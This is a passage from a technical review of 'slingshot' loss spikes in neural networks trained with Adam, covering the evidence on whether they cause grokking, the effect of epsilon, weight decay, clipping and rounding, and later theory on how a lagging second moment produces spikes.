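Thilak and colleagues found slingshots in almost every other setting where they used Adam. They saw both slingshots and generalization on all 18 further arithmetic datasets they tried, which covered operations such as $a^3+b$ modulo 97 with different shares of the table used for training. They also tested other networks, including a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of small squares.

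| Network | Training data | Slingshots with | No slingshots with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-layer transformer | Modular division | Adam | SGD with momentum |
| 12-layer ViT, 10 million weights | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW | |
| Convolutional network, with and without batch normalization | 200 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW | |
| 6-layer fully connected network | 200 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW | |
| 6-layer linear network | 200 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW, RMSProp | Gradient descent with momentum |
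| 4-layer fully connected network | 256 synthetic examples | Adam | |

Most of the small image experiments were only about the optimizer, since a network trained on 200 photographs can't be expected to generalize. The most informative one used a network of six linear layers, which can compute only what a single linear layer can. Its slingshots therefore can't mark the discovery of a more complex kind of solution, though the direction of its classifier could still have changed.

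Liu and colleagues repeated nearly all of these configurations, leaving out the linear networks, and again found spikes. They also added ResNet18, a standard image classifier, which was the only model they tested that showed no spikes.

The table's optimizer comparison is less clean than it looks. On the linear network, all the optimizers used a learning rate of 0.001, so late in training Adam's multiplier could be many orders of magnitude above that of gradient descent. On the division task, Thilak and colleagues gave SGD (gradient descent on small batches) learning rates of up to 0.1 and 1.5 million steps, three times as many as Adam. SGD produced no slingshots and didn't generalize. Liu and colleagues switched from Adam to gradient descent with a learning rate of $10^5$ once the training loss had reached exactly zero. The loss spiked at about the same epoch as under Adam, but it never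 recovered. A very large multiplier therefore seems to be enough to cause a spike, while the recovery and repetition seem to depend on Adam.

Thilak and colleagues also saw slingshots with RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without the first moment. They ran it without momentum, so the averaging in $m_t$ can't be essential to slingshots. They report none with Adagrad, although they don't show a run. Adagrad divides by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. That sum never shrinks, so Adagrad's multiplier on the gradient can't grow back when gradients vanish. If the Adagrad result holds, it suggests that the decay of $v_t$ causes slingshots.

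However, one of their own experiments complicates this. For the synthetic data, Thilak and colleagues put eight clusters of points at the corners of a cube and hid the cube's three dimensions among 125 dimensions of noise. They then varied beta1 and beta2 and still found slingshots when both were zero. With both betas at zero, neither average has any memory and each weight moves by

$$\eta\,\frac{|g_t|}{|g_t|+\epsilon},$$

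which never exceeds the learning rate. The second moment is always up to date, so Shazeer and Stern's explanation, an out-of-date $v_t$ that lets oversized steps through, can't account for these slingshots. What remains is that the multiplier $\eta/(|g_t|+\epsilon)$ becomes very large when gradients are tiny, so that a network with almost nothing left to learn keeps taking steps of nearly normal size. Some settings of the betas produced no slingshots at all. With beta2 at zero and beta1 above 0.2, training diverged, in line with Ma and colleagues' finding that a beta1 far above beta2 makes the loss blow up. (The text gives Adam's epsilon as $10^{-8}$ for these runs, but the captions give $10^{-6}$.)

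### The curvature hypothesis

Thilak and colleagues proposed that the last layer grows until the loss surface becomes strongly curved, and that Adam then amplifies small gradients and pushes the weights out of that region. They illustrated this with a quadratic loss and a simplified Adam without memory, which is equivalent to setting both betas to zero.

Let $A$ be the matrix of second derivatives, with all eigenvalues positive, and let $e_t$ be the vector from the minimum to the current weights. The gradient is then $Ae_t$, and one step gives

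$$e_{t+1} = \left(I - \eta D_t A\right)e_t, \qquad D_t = \mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{|Ae_t|+\epsilon}\right).$$

No entry of $D_t$ can exceed $1/\epsilon$. The optimizer is therefore certain to converge, from any starting point, if the largest eigenvalue of $A$ is below

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\eta}.$$

Ma and colleagues had found the same limit on curvature by studying which minima are stable. At Adam's default settings the limit is $2\times10^{-5}$, whereas gradient descent with the same learning rate tolerates a curvature of 2,000.

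Thilak and colleagues concluded from this that a small epsilon requires the network to find a very flat minimum, and that slingshots occur when it doesn't. A larger epsilon should therefore remove them. Raising epsilon from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ relaxes the curvature limit a thousandfold.

The condition guarantees convergence when it holds, but breaking it doesn't necessarily cause a spike. Suppose a model has one weight and a curvature of 1, which is 50,000 times the limit. Far from the minimum, the weight moves towards it by about 0.001 per step. Close to the minimum it overshoots, and it ends up alternating forever between about $+0.0005$ and $-0.0005$, where the loss is about $1.25\times10^{-7}$. This example shows why Adam can't settle at the minimum, but not why the loss would spike after thousands of quiet steps. Explaining a spike requires a loss whose shape changes as the weights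 grow, or a running average that lags behind the gradients.

Thilak and colleagues also looked for high curvature in the trained transformer. They measured it along the direction in which the optimizer was moving,

$$\frac{u_t^\top H_t u_t}{\lVert u_t\rVert^2},$$

where $u_t$ is the update and $H_t$ the Hessian. On modular addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, this quantity peaked briefly whenever the norm went from growth to plateau, then settled back down.

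The curvature peaks fit the hypothesis, but they would probably appear even if it were false. With two classes, the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the margin is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. It equals $4.5\times10^{-5}$ at a margin of 10 and 0.25 at a margin of zero, so a spike that reduces the margins from 10 to zero raises this factor more than 5,000-fold, whatever caused the spike. To support the hypothesis, the curvature would have to rise before the loss does, and a peak near the transition doesn't show which rose first. The measurement also uses the Hessian without Adam's rescaling, so one can't compare it with the stability limit of $38/\eta$ that Cohen and colleagues derived for preconditioned sharpness.

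Thilak and colleagues wrote that they had no satisfactory theoretical explanation, and they removed their attempts at a rigorous definition. Liu and colleagues have since proposed that the spikes originate in rounding error in the cross-entropy loss.

### The sweep over Adam's epsilon

The paper became widely known for its claim that grokking depends on slingshots. The main evidence is a set of division runs that differ only in Adam's epsilon. At $10^{-8}$, the network went through many slingshots and grokked. At larger values, it had fewer slingshots and grokked later. At $10^{-5}$, the largest value in this sweep, it had no slingshots and showed no sign of generalizing after 500,000 updates. Every run that grokked also had slingshots.

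Thilak and colleagues extended the sweep to other arithmetic operations and other fractions of the data used for training, with similar results. Runs with slingshots and grokking generalized better than runs with neither. They also classed some runs as having slingshots but no grokking, so even by their account a slingshot isn't sufficient for generalization.

A further comparison concerned how far the weights had travelled. For addition, multiplication and division, they computed the cosine distance between the current and the initial weights,

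$$1 - \frac{w_t\cdot w_0}{\lVert w_t\rVert\,\lVert w_0\rVert},$$

separately for the last layer and for all the layers below it. This ignores growth and registers only a change of direction. The last layer moved away from its starting point faster than the rest. The lower layers, which produce the features, moved much farther in the runs with epsilon at $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, which had slingshots, than in the runs at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, which had none. This partly makes up for the blind spot in the single-step measure, since features that merely swing back and forth wouldn't accumulate distance. It suggests that the lower layers really do end up somewhere else.

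Adam's epsilon prevents slingshots, but it also shrinks every step taken when gradients are small. The table gives the step for a steady gradient as a multiple of the learning rate.

| Gradient size | Step at epsilon $10^{-8}$ | Step at epsilon $10^{-5}$ | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 1.00 | 0.99 | about 1 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.91 | 0.0099 | 92 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.091 | 0.0001 | 909 |

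Early in training the two epsilon settings behave almost identically, which is why the network can still fit its training data with epsilon at $10^{-5}$. Once the gradients have shrunk to $10^{-7}$, 500,000 updates at the larger epsilon move the weights about as far as 5,400 at the smaller one. The default run needed 100,000 updates before held-out accuracy began to rise.

This overstates the slowdown somewhat, because a network that moves more slowly also keeps larger gradients for longer. But a fivefold slowdown would be enough to delay the start of generalization past the end of the run, and gradients of about $2.5\times10^{-6}$ are small enough to cause it. With two classes and features of size 1, gradients of this size correspond to a margin of about 13.

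So the network at $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ may have failed to grok because it had no slingshots, or because it had almost stopped moving. The intermediate runs can't distinguish these explanations, since under both, grokking would come later as epsilon rises. The cosine distances can't either, because weights that take smaller steps travel less far with or without slingshots. Liu and colleagues agree that a larger epsilon works by capping the multiplier. They found that $10^{-6}$ made the spikes rarer and $10^{-5}$ eliminated them, but they didn't test the effect on grokking. A fair test would remove the spikes while leaving the late steps at full size, or run the network at $10^{-5}$ for many times longer.

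On the synthetic data, by contrast, the run with the highest held-out accuracy used an epsilon of $10^{-5}$ and had a slingshot. The value of epsilon that prevents slingshots evidently depends on the task, and a small epsilon isn't always best for generalization.

The timing within a single run is better evidence, because epsilon is the same throughout. If held-out accuracy stays flat while the norm grows and then jumps when the loss spikes, a general slowdown can't explain the jump. Even so, the instability itself may not be necessary. When the training loss is near zero, it provides hardly any gradient to learn from, and a spike restores the gradients by raising the loss. Anything else that kept the gradients from vanishing might work as well.

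### Photographs instead of arithmetic

The link between slingshots and generalization is less consistent for image data. Thilak and colleagues trained a larger ViT on 10,000 to 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 at three learning rates. The best test accuracy usually came after the first slingshot, but in some runs it came before, and some runs had no slingshot. When they trained on all 50,000 images at a learning rate of 0.0001, test accuracy peaked in the epochs after a slingshot, with the highest value very late in training.

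The before-and-after comparison is biased in favour of slingshots because it counts everything that follows the first slingshot as "after", including long stretches of calm training. If the first slingshot came early enough, a network that improved slowly and steadily for unrelated reasons would also have its best result after it. Soudry and colleagues' theory of a slowly improving separator predicts this kind of improvement for gradient descent, even without spikes.

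### Generalization without slingshots

The strongest evidence that slingshots are not always needed is in Thilak and colleagues' appendix, where they tried to get the benefits without the instability.

The first experiment added weight decay to the division run, at strengths from 0 to 1. As weight decay increased, the slingshots disappeared and the network reached high held-out accuracy quickly, without the earlier delay. The same happened on addition and multiplication. The paper's main text describes training with weight decay as stable, but the appendix reports that the loss and accuracy curves were still unstable. Training was therefore unstable even without the slingshot cycle, which is one reason to distinguish "loss spike" from "slingshot".

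Their other method fixed the scale of the last layer outright. They divided both its weights and its input features by their norms and computed each logit as

$$z_k = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{w_k\cdot f(x)}{\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert f(x)\rVert},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is a constant chosen in advance. With $\tau=0.25$, the network fitted the division data without instability, and its held-out accuracy rose late in training to a high level. This is grokking without a slingshot. On multiplication, the same temperature gave almost perfect held-out accuracy. On subtraction it did too, but there the instability returned very late in the run.

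One can see from the formula why the temperature matters. The cosine lies between $-1$ and $1$, so no margin can exceed $2/\tau$. With 97 possible answers, the residual probability then has a floor:

- At $\tau=1$, the margin can't exceed 2, and wrong answers keep at least 93% of the probability. The network can't fit the data closely.
- At $\tau=0.25$, the largest margin is 8 and the floor is about 3%. The network can be right with confidence, and the gradient never vanishes.
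- At $\tau=0.1$, the largest margin is 20 and the floor drops to about $2\times10^{-7}$. Gradients can become tiny again.

Thilak and colleagues found that low temperatures improved the fit to the training data and made training unstable. This is what one would expect if vanishing gradients cause slingshots, and it fits the idea that a network can keep learning without spikes as long as its gradients don't vanish.

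They thought that the various methods all keep the weight norm from growing without limit, and that this may matter most for generalization. On this view, a slingshot is a crude way of limiting the weight norm in a network trained without regularization. They considered the instability and longer training drawbacks, and expected more efficient methods to replace the slingshot.

The claim about grokking therefore holds at most for networks trained without other regularization. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reported one-layer transformers that grokked with weight decay and no slingshots. According to *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), whether spikes appear to help or hurt depends on how the weight norm is controlled.

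### What changed between the versions

Thilak and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in late 2022, with its original title and central claim. They wrote that, without explicit regularization, grokking "almost exclusively happens at the onset of *Slingshots*, and is absent without it". This is slightly inconsistent, because "almost" allows exceptions that "absent" rules out.

*The Slingshot Effect* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, came out in April 2024. It dropped grokking from the title and presented the phenomenon primarily as an optimizer anomaly. It also replaced "mechanism" with "effect", a better word for something without an agreed explanation, and "almost exclusively" with "predominantly". The abstract still describes the optimizer's bias as surprising, but no longer as useful. Apple's page for the paper, which gives a slightly different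 title, refers to the "Adam-Family" of methods instead of adaptive methods in general. That is closer to the evidence, given what Thilak and colleagues reported about Adagrad.

The 2024 abstract words one claim more broadly than the 2022 version. In 2022, the abstract limited the claim that grokking is absent without slingshots to training without explicit regularization. The 2024 abstract says that grokking is absent without slingshots "even in the absence of explicit regularization", which, read literally, includes regularized networks. The 2022 appendix had already reported counterexamples in such networks. The new wording is probably just loose, because the rest of the abstract is more cautious than before.

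The journal version also noted a possible similarity to output logit divergence, a problem in long language-model training in which the average logit drifts towards minus infinity. Liu and colleagues at first suspected a common origin too, but they couldn't reproduce the downward drift. In their language models, which had 19 million and 150 million weights, the logits drifted upwards.

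## Replications and interventions on the link to grokking, 2023 to 2024

When Thilak and colleagues raised Adam's epsilon, the slingshots disappeared, but the network's updates late in training also shrank, so either change could have prevented grokking. Over the next two years, other researchers varied network depth, regularization, gradient size, the loss function and the numerical precision of the loss, and many of their networks grokked without slingshots.

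### Grokking in one-layer transformers

The clearest cases come from Nanda, Chan and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, and each step used the full training set. The network soon reached 100% training accuracy, and held-out accuracy approached 100% after around 10,000 steps. The network grokked with all five random seeds. Many of their one-layer networks had no slingshots, so Nanda and colleagues concluded that grokking doesn't require slingshots if there is weight decay or other regularization.

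Whether the network grokked depended on the type of regularization. With dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, in place of weight decay, it grokked in all three runs at each of two dropout rates, 0.2 and 0.5. With a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, it never grokked. The one-layer network also didn't grok without any regularization. This last result is compatible with the 2022 claim by Thilak and colleagues, which covered only networks without explicit regularization. If the unregularized runs also had no slingshots, they behaved as that claim predicts.

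### The circuit forms before accuracy jumps

Nanda and colleagues also worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number into a set of angles, adds the angles, and scores every possible answer $c$ by how well it matches the total. The logit for $c$ is approximately

$$z_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),$$

where the sum runs over just five frequencies $k$. Each cosine peaks at the right answer, but a single one hardly separates it from some of the wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 out of 1. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores $-0.990$, so adding the waves together leaves only the right answer with a high total.

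The formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits. To check that the network really depends on these waves, the researchers deleted parts of its output. Without the five frequencies the network did badly, while keeping only those frequencies lowered its held-out loss by 70%. They could therefore follow the circuit through training with two measures:

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task alone.
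- Excluded loss is the training loss when those five frequencies are missing. It rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit instead of on memorized answers.

For the first 1,400 steps, the network only memorized. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, it built the circuit. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall during this period, although the ordinary training and held-out losses stayed flat. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost its memorized solution and held-out loss dropped suddenly. The sum of squared weights fell throughout the last two periods, whereas the last layer's norm grows in a slingshot cycle.

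*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, still attributes grokking in such networks to this gradual growth. It also reports a 2023 explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which weight decay favors a generalizing circuit over a less efficient memorizing one.

These results weaken the argument from timing. In the division run, held-out accuracy often jumped at a spike, which suggested that the network learned something at that point. But accuracy can jump long after the network has learned the general method, once the memorized solution no longer interferes. A spike might therefore raise accuracy by destroying the memorized solution. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) made a similar guess in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the earlier write-up of this research. They guessed that a generalizing solution may survive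 slingshots better than a memorizing one, but didn't test this. Their guess also assumes that a generalizing circuit is already forming. In the one-layer run without weight decay that Nanda and colleagues examined, excluded loss never rose, so there was apparently no such circuit for a spike to reveal.

The write-up also describes a change inside the network that barely showed in the loss. At around step 43,000, long after grokking, the network began to attend to the input's equals sign, which it had previously ignored. Training loss fell slightly and held-out loss rose. The cause is unknown, but the example shows that a network can change how it computes without a loss spike.

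### Deeper networks and lower precision

Slingshots were common when Nanda and colleagues trained two-layer networks. These networks also grokked to some degree, and in the run that was plotted, excluded loss again rose fairly smoothly before held-out loss fell. All five two-layer networks learned the same general method as the one-layer networks, though the frequencies varied between runs, as they did with one layer. Slingshots therefore don't seem to have led to a different algorithm.

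The slingshots don't seem to have produced a better final result either. All five two-layer networks classified nearly all held-out pairs correctly, but three of them ended with a held-out loss between 0.017 and 0.065, compared with about $2\times10^{-7}$ for the one-layer networks. The gap may reflect lasting damage from the instability, or the last measurement may have fallen near a spike. The networks also differed in depth, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of slingshots.

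In one-layer networks, the researchers could induce slingshots by computing the loss at lower precision. Nanda and Lieberum's code normally converted the logits to a higher-precision format first. When they removed this conversion and changed nothing else, the loss curve filled with spikes.

Their explanation starts from the gap between 1 and the next larger number in 32-bit arithmetic, about $1.19\times10^{-7}$. The loss on an example is the logarithm of 1 plus a small number, and it rounds to zero once that number is below half the gap. With two classes, this happens at margins above about 16.6. They argued that the gradient also rounds to zero, which in effect removes the example from the training set. A network that is memorizing tends to push its outputs on unseen examples to extreme values, and it now does the same to the removed examples. This produces a harmful gradient, which Adam's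 running average prolongs until the loss spikes.

Nanda and colleagues gave a more general explanation in 2023, in which rounding makes some gradients zero and so widens the differences in gradient size that Adam has to handle. Neither this explanation nor the earlier one came with a detailed test, and Liu and colleagues later developed a fuller explanation based on rounding. But changing the precision is a much cleaner intervention than increasing epsilon, because it doesn't change the optimizer's settings.

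### Clipping the gradient

Another approach is to make the spikes smaller. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 and on multiplying permutations. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001, a beta2 of 0.98 and a weight decay of 1, and computed each gradient on the full training set. When trained on half of the addition table, the network fitted its training data in under 300 steps and generalized after about 7,000.

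Slingshots appeared in these runs despite the weight decay, as they had in Nanda and colleagues' two-layer networks. Thilak and colleagues had seen them disappear as weight decay increased, so weight decay doesn't eliminate slingshots in every set-up. On many datasets the slingshots also continued after the network had generalized, when there was little left to learn.

Between slingshots, the gradient was almost zero and the weights hardly changed direction from step to step. The Hessian had no negative eigenvalues, and the curvature was much larger in one direction than in the others. At a slingshot, the curvature changed abruptly and the smallest eigenvalue became negative. Notsawo and colleagues picture the weights moving along a narrow valley, nearly flat along the floor and steep across it. A small displacement across the valley produces a large gradient, which could plausibly start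 a spike. However, they compared the curvature with $2/\eta$, the limit for plain gradient descent. For Adam, the relevant quantity is preconditioned sharpness, which they didn't measure.

They then clipped the gradient, scaling it down whenever its norm exceeded a threshold. The spikes became smaller, and the network still generalized, but more slowly. An extremely low learning rate had the same two effects. They don't report the thresholds or the length of the delay.

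The learning-rate result is weak evidence, since a network that takes smaller steps will need more of them. Clipping is harder to interpret under Adam, because dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ largely cancels any constant rescaling of the gradient. For example, suppose a weight has $\sqrt{v_t}$ at $10^{-6}$ and its gradient jumps to 0.01. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.98$, and ignoring any earlier momentum, the first step is 0.71 times the learning rate. If clipping reduces the new gradient to $10^{-4}$, the step is still 0.71 times the learning rate. The step shrinks to 0.1 times the learning rate only when clipping reduces the gradient to about $10^{-6}$, the size of the earlier gradients. This may be why the spikes got smaller as the clipping threshold approached zero.

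Clipping thus mainly affects sudden increases in the gradient, which makes it a more targeted test than raising epsilon. The slower generalization is some evidence that the spikes were helping. The evidence would be stronger if the paper reported the size of the delay and showed that clipping did not change steps outside the spikes.

Notsawo and colleagues tried to predict grokking from the start of a run. They varied the learning rate and weight decay, and found that settings with stronger low-frequency oscillations in the training loss over the first 400 steps were more likely to generalize by step 10,000. Slingshots come after the network has fitted its training data, so these early oscillations aren't slingshots. The correlation also doesn't show that the oscillations cause generalization, because learning rate and weight decay affect both.

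### Slingshots with a hinge loss

In informal, unreviewed experiments from 2024, one researcher replaced the cross-entropy loss and trained a network on sparse parity. Each example in this task is a string of 40 bits, and its label depends only on whether the number of 1s in three particular positions is odd or even. The network has to find the right three positions out of 9,880 possible combinations. It had one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the researcher trained it using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01 and otherwise default settings.

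With labels $y = \pm 1$ and network output $\hat y$, the hinge loss on an example is

$$\max(0,\; 1 - y\hat y).$$

Once $y\hat y$ exceeds 1 on every training example, both the loss and its gradient are exactly zero. Cross-entropy never reaches this point in exact arithmetic. A slingshot then develops as follows:

1. The network fits all its training examples with enough room to spare, and the gradient disappears. The first moment $m_t$ decays quickly and the second moment $v_t$ decays slowly.
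2. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, because AdamW applies it outside the adaptive step.
3. Eventually the output on some example becomes too small, and a gradient returns.
4. By this time $v_t$ may be close to zero, so the first steps are too large and the loss spikes.

The first step is the case Kingma and Ba had worked out, a gradient that arrives after a long run of zeros, and at the default settings it is about 3.2 learning rates. If the gradient then keeps the same value $g$, the steps get larger still. After $n$ such steps, $m_t$ has reached $(1-\beta_1^n)g$ and $v_t$ has reached $(1-\beta_2^n)g^2$. Ignoring Adam's epsilon and the bias correction, which has worn off by then, the size of step $n$ is

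$$\eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1^n}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^n}}.$$

At first the numerator grows in proportion to $n$, while the denominator grows only as $\sqrt n$. The table gives the resulting steps as multiples of the learning rate.

| Step after the gradient returns | beta2 = 0.999 | beta2 = 0.99 | beta2 = 0.999, optimizer freshly reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
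| 10 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

At the default beta2, ten steps move each weight by a total of about 55 times the learning rate, or 0.55 in these experiments. For comparison, a common initialization for a layer with 40 inputs keeps every weight between -0.16 and 0.16. Real gradients don't stay constant, but the experimenter found that successive gradients were positively correlated on average. Slingshots also occurred with beta2 at 0.99, where they seemed smaller and more frequent. This is consistent with the table, where the steps grow less at 0.99. $v_t$ also decays faster between slingshots at that setting.

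One reason this step raises the loss, even though it follows the gradient, is that only examples that violate the hinge condition contribute to the gradient. The first violation may involve just a few examples, but the step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, regardless of how much that weight matters. The network can then start getting many other examples wrong.

The steps are this large only if $v_t$ has had time to decay. With the usual default weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, each weight shrinks by 0.01% per step while $\sqrt{v_t}$ shrinks by 0.05%. The weights halve after roughly 7,000 steps, by which time $\sqrt{v_t}$ has fallen to about 1/32 of its starting value. If the gradient then returns at its earlier size, the first step is about 2.2 times the learning rate. A shorter quiet period gives a smaller step. In one run the gradient returned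 twice without causing a slingshot, and the experimenter suspected that $v_t$ was still too large.

The hinge loss has no softmax, and its gradient is zero by definition rather than through rounding, so this kind of slingshot can't result from rounding error in the softmax. Rounding could still be a cause elsewhere, particularly since the two cycles differ. In Thilak and colleagues' runs, the last layer's norm grows before the spike. With the hinge loss, the weights shrink first, and their norm jumps during the spike because the returning gradient counteracts the shrinkage. The hinge version also depends on weight decay, which the division run didn't use. Without it, the weights would stop changing once the hinge loss reached zero.

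The explanation only partly applies to cross-entropy. The gradient never disappeared, because weight decay and the pull toward larger weights worked against each other, but it became small enough for $v_t$ to decay exponentially. The steps during a slingshot were again unusually large and mostly increased the weights. The experimenter found no slingshots with Adam in place of AdamW, and couldn't reproduce Thilak and colleagues' slingshots with no weight decay or with both betas at zero. The experimenter suggested that several instabilities may produce the same kind of loss curve.

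### Effects on held-out loss

The parity experiments also measured whether slingshots improve generalization. Over 100 cross-entropy runs, a slingshot began when training loss, having fallen below 0.01, rose above 0.1, and it ended when the loss dropped below 0.01 again. The experimenter compared held-out loss before and after each slingshot with the change over calm intervals of equal length. A third comparison started just before a slingshot and moved the weights the same distance in a random direction. If the reported log ratios are natural logarithms, the median changes are:

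| Interval | Median log ratio of held-out loss | Change in held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| With a slingshot | −0.438 | 35% lower |
| Without a slingshot | −0.039 | 4% lower |
| After a random jump | −0.369 | 31% lower |

The difference between slingshots and calm intervals is statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit of slingshots, because a calm interval late in training can begin when the network already generalizes and has little room to improve. The random jumps avoid this problem because they start from the same points as the slingshots. They did almost as well, and the remaining difference isn't statistically significant. Most of the benefit may therefore come from displacing the weights and letting the network fit the data again, in which case the direction in which Adam moves the weights adds little.

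The experimenter also tried to suppress the slingshots by resetting AdamW just before they occurred. A reset clears both moments and restarts the bias correction, so a steady gradient produces steps equal in size to the learning rate, as the first table shows. The spikes became much smaller but didn't vanish, and keeping them small took repeated resets. A run with resets finished with a clearly higher held-out loss than an ordinary run from the same starting weights.

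The local learning coefficient was consistent with this. It fell along with held-out loss after the slingshot in the ordinary run, and it ended higher in the run with resets. This suggests that the slingshot moved the network to a simpler solution. However, these are single runs of a very small network, and a reset may affect training in ways other than shrinking the spikes.

By the end of 2024, it was clear that grokking doesn't require slingshots, at least in networks with weight decay or dropout. Slingshots seemed to speed up grokking in some set-ups but not others. Clipping them delayed generalization in Notsawo and colleagues' transformers, and the parity network did worse when they were suppressed, but one-layer transformers generalized well without them. Thilak and colleagues had made their claim about networks without regularization, and none of these experiments removed the spikes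 from such networks while keeping the rest of training the same.

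## How a lagging second moment produces a spike, 2025 to 2026

In the hinge-loss experiments, the second moment had time to decay because the gradient fell to zero. Under most losses the gradient only becomes small, and it grows again once training turns unstable. That growth should raise $v_t$, lower the step multiplier and end the instability before the loss spikes. Bai and colleagues posted a paper in June 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They explained why this correction can come too late.

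### The delay on a quadratic

Their clearest example is the parabola $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, whose gradient is $\theta$. With $\beta_1$ at 0.9 and $\beta_2$ at 0.99, the loss fell smoothly until step 782, when preconditioned sharpness passed the stability limit of $38/\eta$. The weight then overshot the minimum by increasing amounts, so the gradient grew, but $v_t$ kept shrinking until step 845. During this stretch $\sqrt{v_t}$ fell about 0.5% per step, the rate at which it would fall with no gradient.

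Rearranging the update rule shows why:

$$v_t - v_{t-1} = (1-\beta_2)\left(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}\right).$$

The second moment rises only if the current gradient is larger than $\sqrt{v_{t-1}}$, however fast the gradient is growing. While the gradient is far below that level, $v_t$ is approximately $\beta_2 v_{t-1}$. Bai and colleagues call this the decoupling of $v_t$ from the squared gradient.

Over 63 steps of decay, $\sqrt{v_t}$ falls by a further 27%, which raises preconditioned sharpness to about 1.37 times the limit. With momentum, the oscillation is tripling at every step by the end of those steps. The product of the growth factors over all 63 steps is roughly $10^{19}$.

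The gradient can grow this much without affecting $v_t$ because it had become so small. Over most of the stable range, each step multiplies the gradient by $\sqrt{\beta_1}$, or 0.949. After 700 steps, the gradient is about $10^{16}$ times smaller, while $\sqrt{v_t}$ has fallen only about 34-fold.

With beta1 at 0.6 and beta2 at 0.5, Bai and colleagues saw no spike. The second moment stayed close to the squared gradient, preconditioned sharpness hovered around its limit, and the loss oscillated only slightly. The decay rates may again explain why. The gradient shrinks to about 0.775 of its previous value each step, and $\sqrt{v_t}$ can shrink to 0.707 of its previous value, so it can keep up with the gradient. When the gradient starts to grow, it is already large enough to raise $v_t$.

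Because the numbers in the spiking run are tiny, Bai and colleagues tested whether rounding caused the spike. They set both Adam's epsilon and the learning rate to 0.001, which keeps the multiplier below 1. Adam then reached a loss of $10^{-300}$ without a spike, which suggests that rounding was not the cause. They also ran Adagrad on the same parabola. Its multiplier only falls, which rules out this kind of spike, consistent with what Thilak and colleagues had reported.

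### The five stages

Bai and colleagues divide a spike into five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. Gradients shrink in some layers, $v_t$ decays, and preconditioned sharpness rises.
3. Preconditioned sharpness passes the limit. The weights oscillate more and more widely along the unstable direction, and eventually the loss rises, while $v_t$ is still too slow to respond.
4. The gradient outgrows $\sqrt{v_t}$, so $v_t$ rises and preconditioned sharpness falls.
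5. Preconditioned sharpness drops below the limit, and the loss falls again.

They proved that Adam goes through these stages on the parabola when beta1 is zero. Leaving out Adam's epsilon, each step is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{v_t}}\right)\theta_t.$$

The weight shrinks as long as $\sqrt{v_t}$ is above $\eta/2$. It soon becomes much smaller than $\eta/2$, and $v_t$, an average of past values of $\theta^2$, falls too. Once $\sqrt{v_t}$ drops below $\eta/2$, the factor in brackets is less than $-1$ and the weight grows at least geometrically. Eventually $\theta^2$ exceeds $v_t$ and pushes it up. The weight keeps growing while $\sqrt{v_t}$ is below $\eta/2$, so it eventually exceeds $\eta/2$ itself and raises $\sqrt{v_t}$ back above that value. The weight then shrinks again.

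The proof requires a starting weight above $\eta/2$ and a beta2 that isn't too small. For a starting weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, beta2 must be above about 0.54. The theorem guarantees one pass through the stages but allows the last stage to continue indefinitely, so it doesn't prove that spikes recur. It also sets no minimum height, so it covers small oscillations as well as spikes.

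Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, proved more about recurrence, with momentum included, for quadratics that curve in only one direction, which need not line up with any single weight. If Adam's epsilon is small enough to allow instability, preconditioned sharpness can't remain more than about half a percent below the limit forever at the default betas. When it is above the limit, the weights usually move away from the minimum until $v_t$ recovers, but from some starting states momentum keeps carrying them toward the minimum even though the step is nominally unstable.

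Adam can still become unstable when the learning rate falls over time, even though this lowers the multiplier directly. A second theorem by Bai and colleagues covers schedules in which the learning rate falls as $(t+1)^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If beta2 is close enough to 1, Adam on the parabola still violates the stability condition at some point, because the learning rate falls as a power of time, whereas $\sqrt{v_t}$ can fall exponentially. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the learning rate drops by 29% between steps 1,000 and 2,000, while $\sqrt{v_t}$ can drop about 150-fold at a beta2 of 0.99. The theorem gives no threshold for beta2, and it doesn't cover schedules that reach zero at a fixed step.

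### Curvature along the gradient

In a network with many weights, passing the limit doesn't raise the loss immediately. The weights become unstable in one direction while the loss continues to fall in the others. Bai and colleagues therefore looked for a quantity that passes the limit when the loss itself turns upward. For a step of plain gradient descent, a second-order expansion gives

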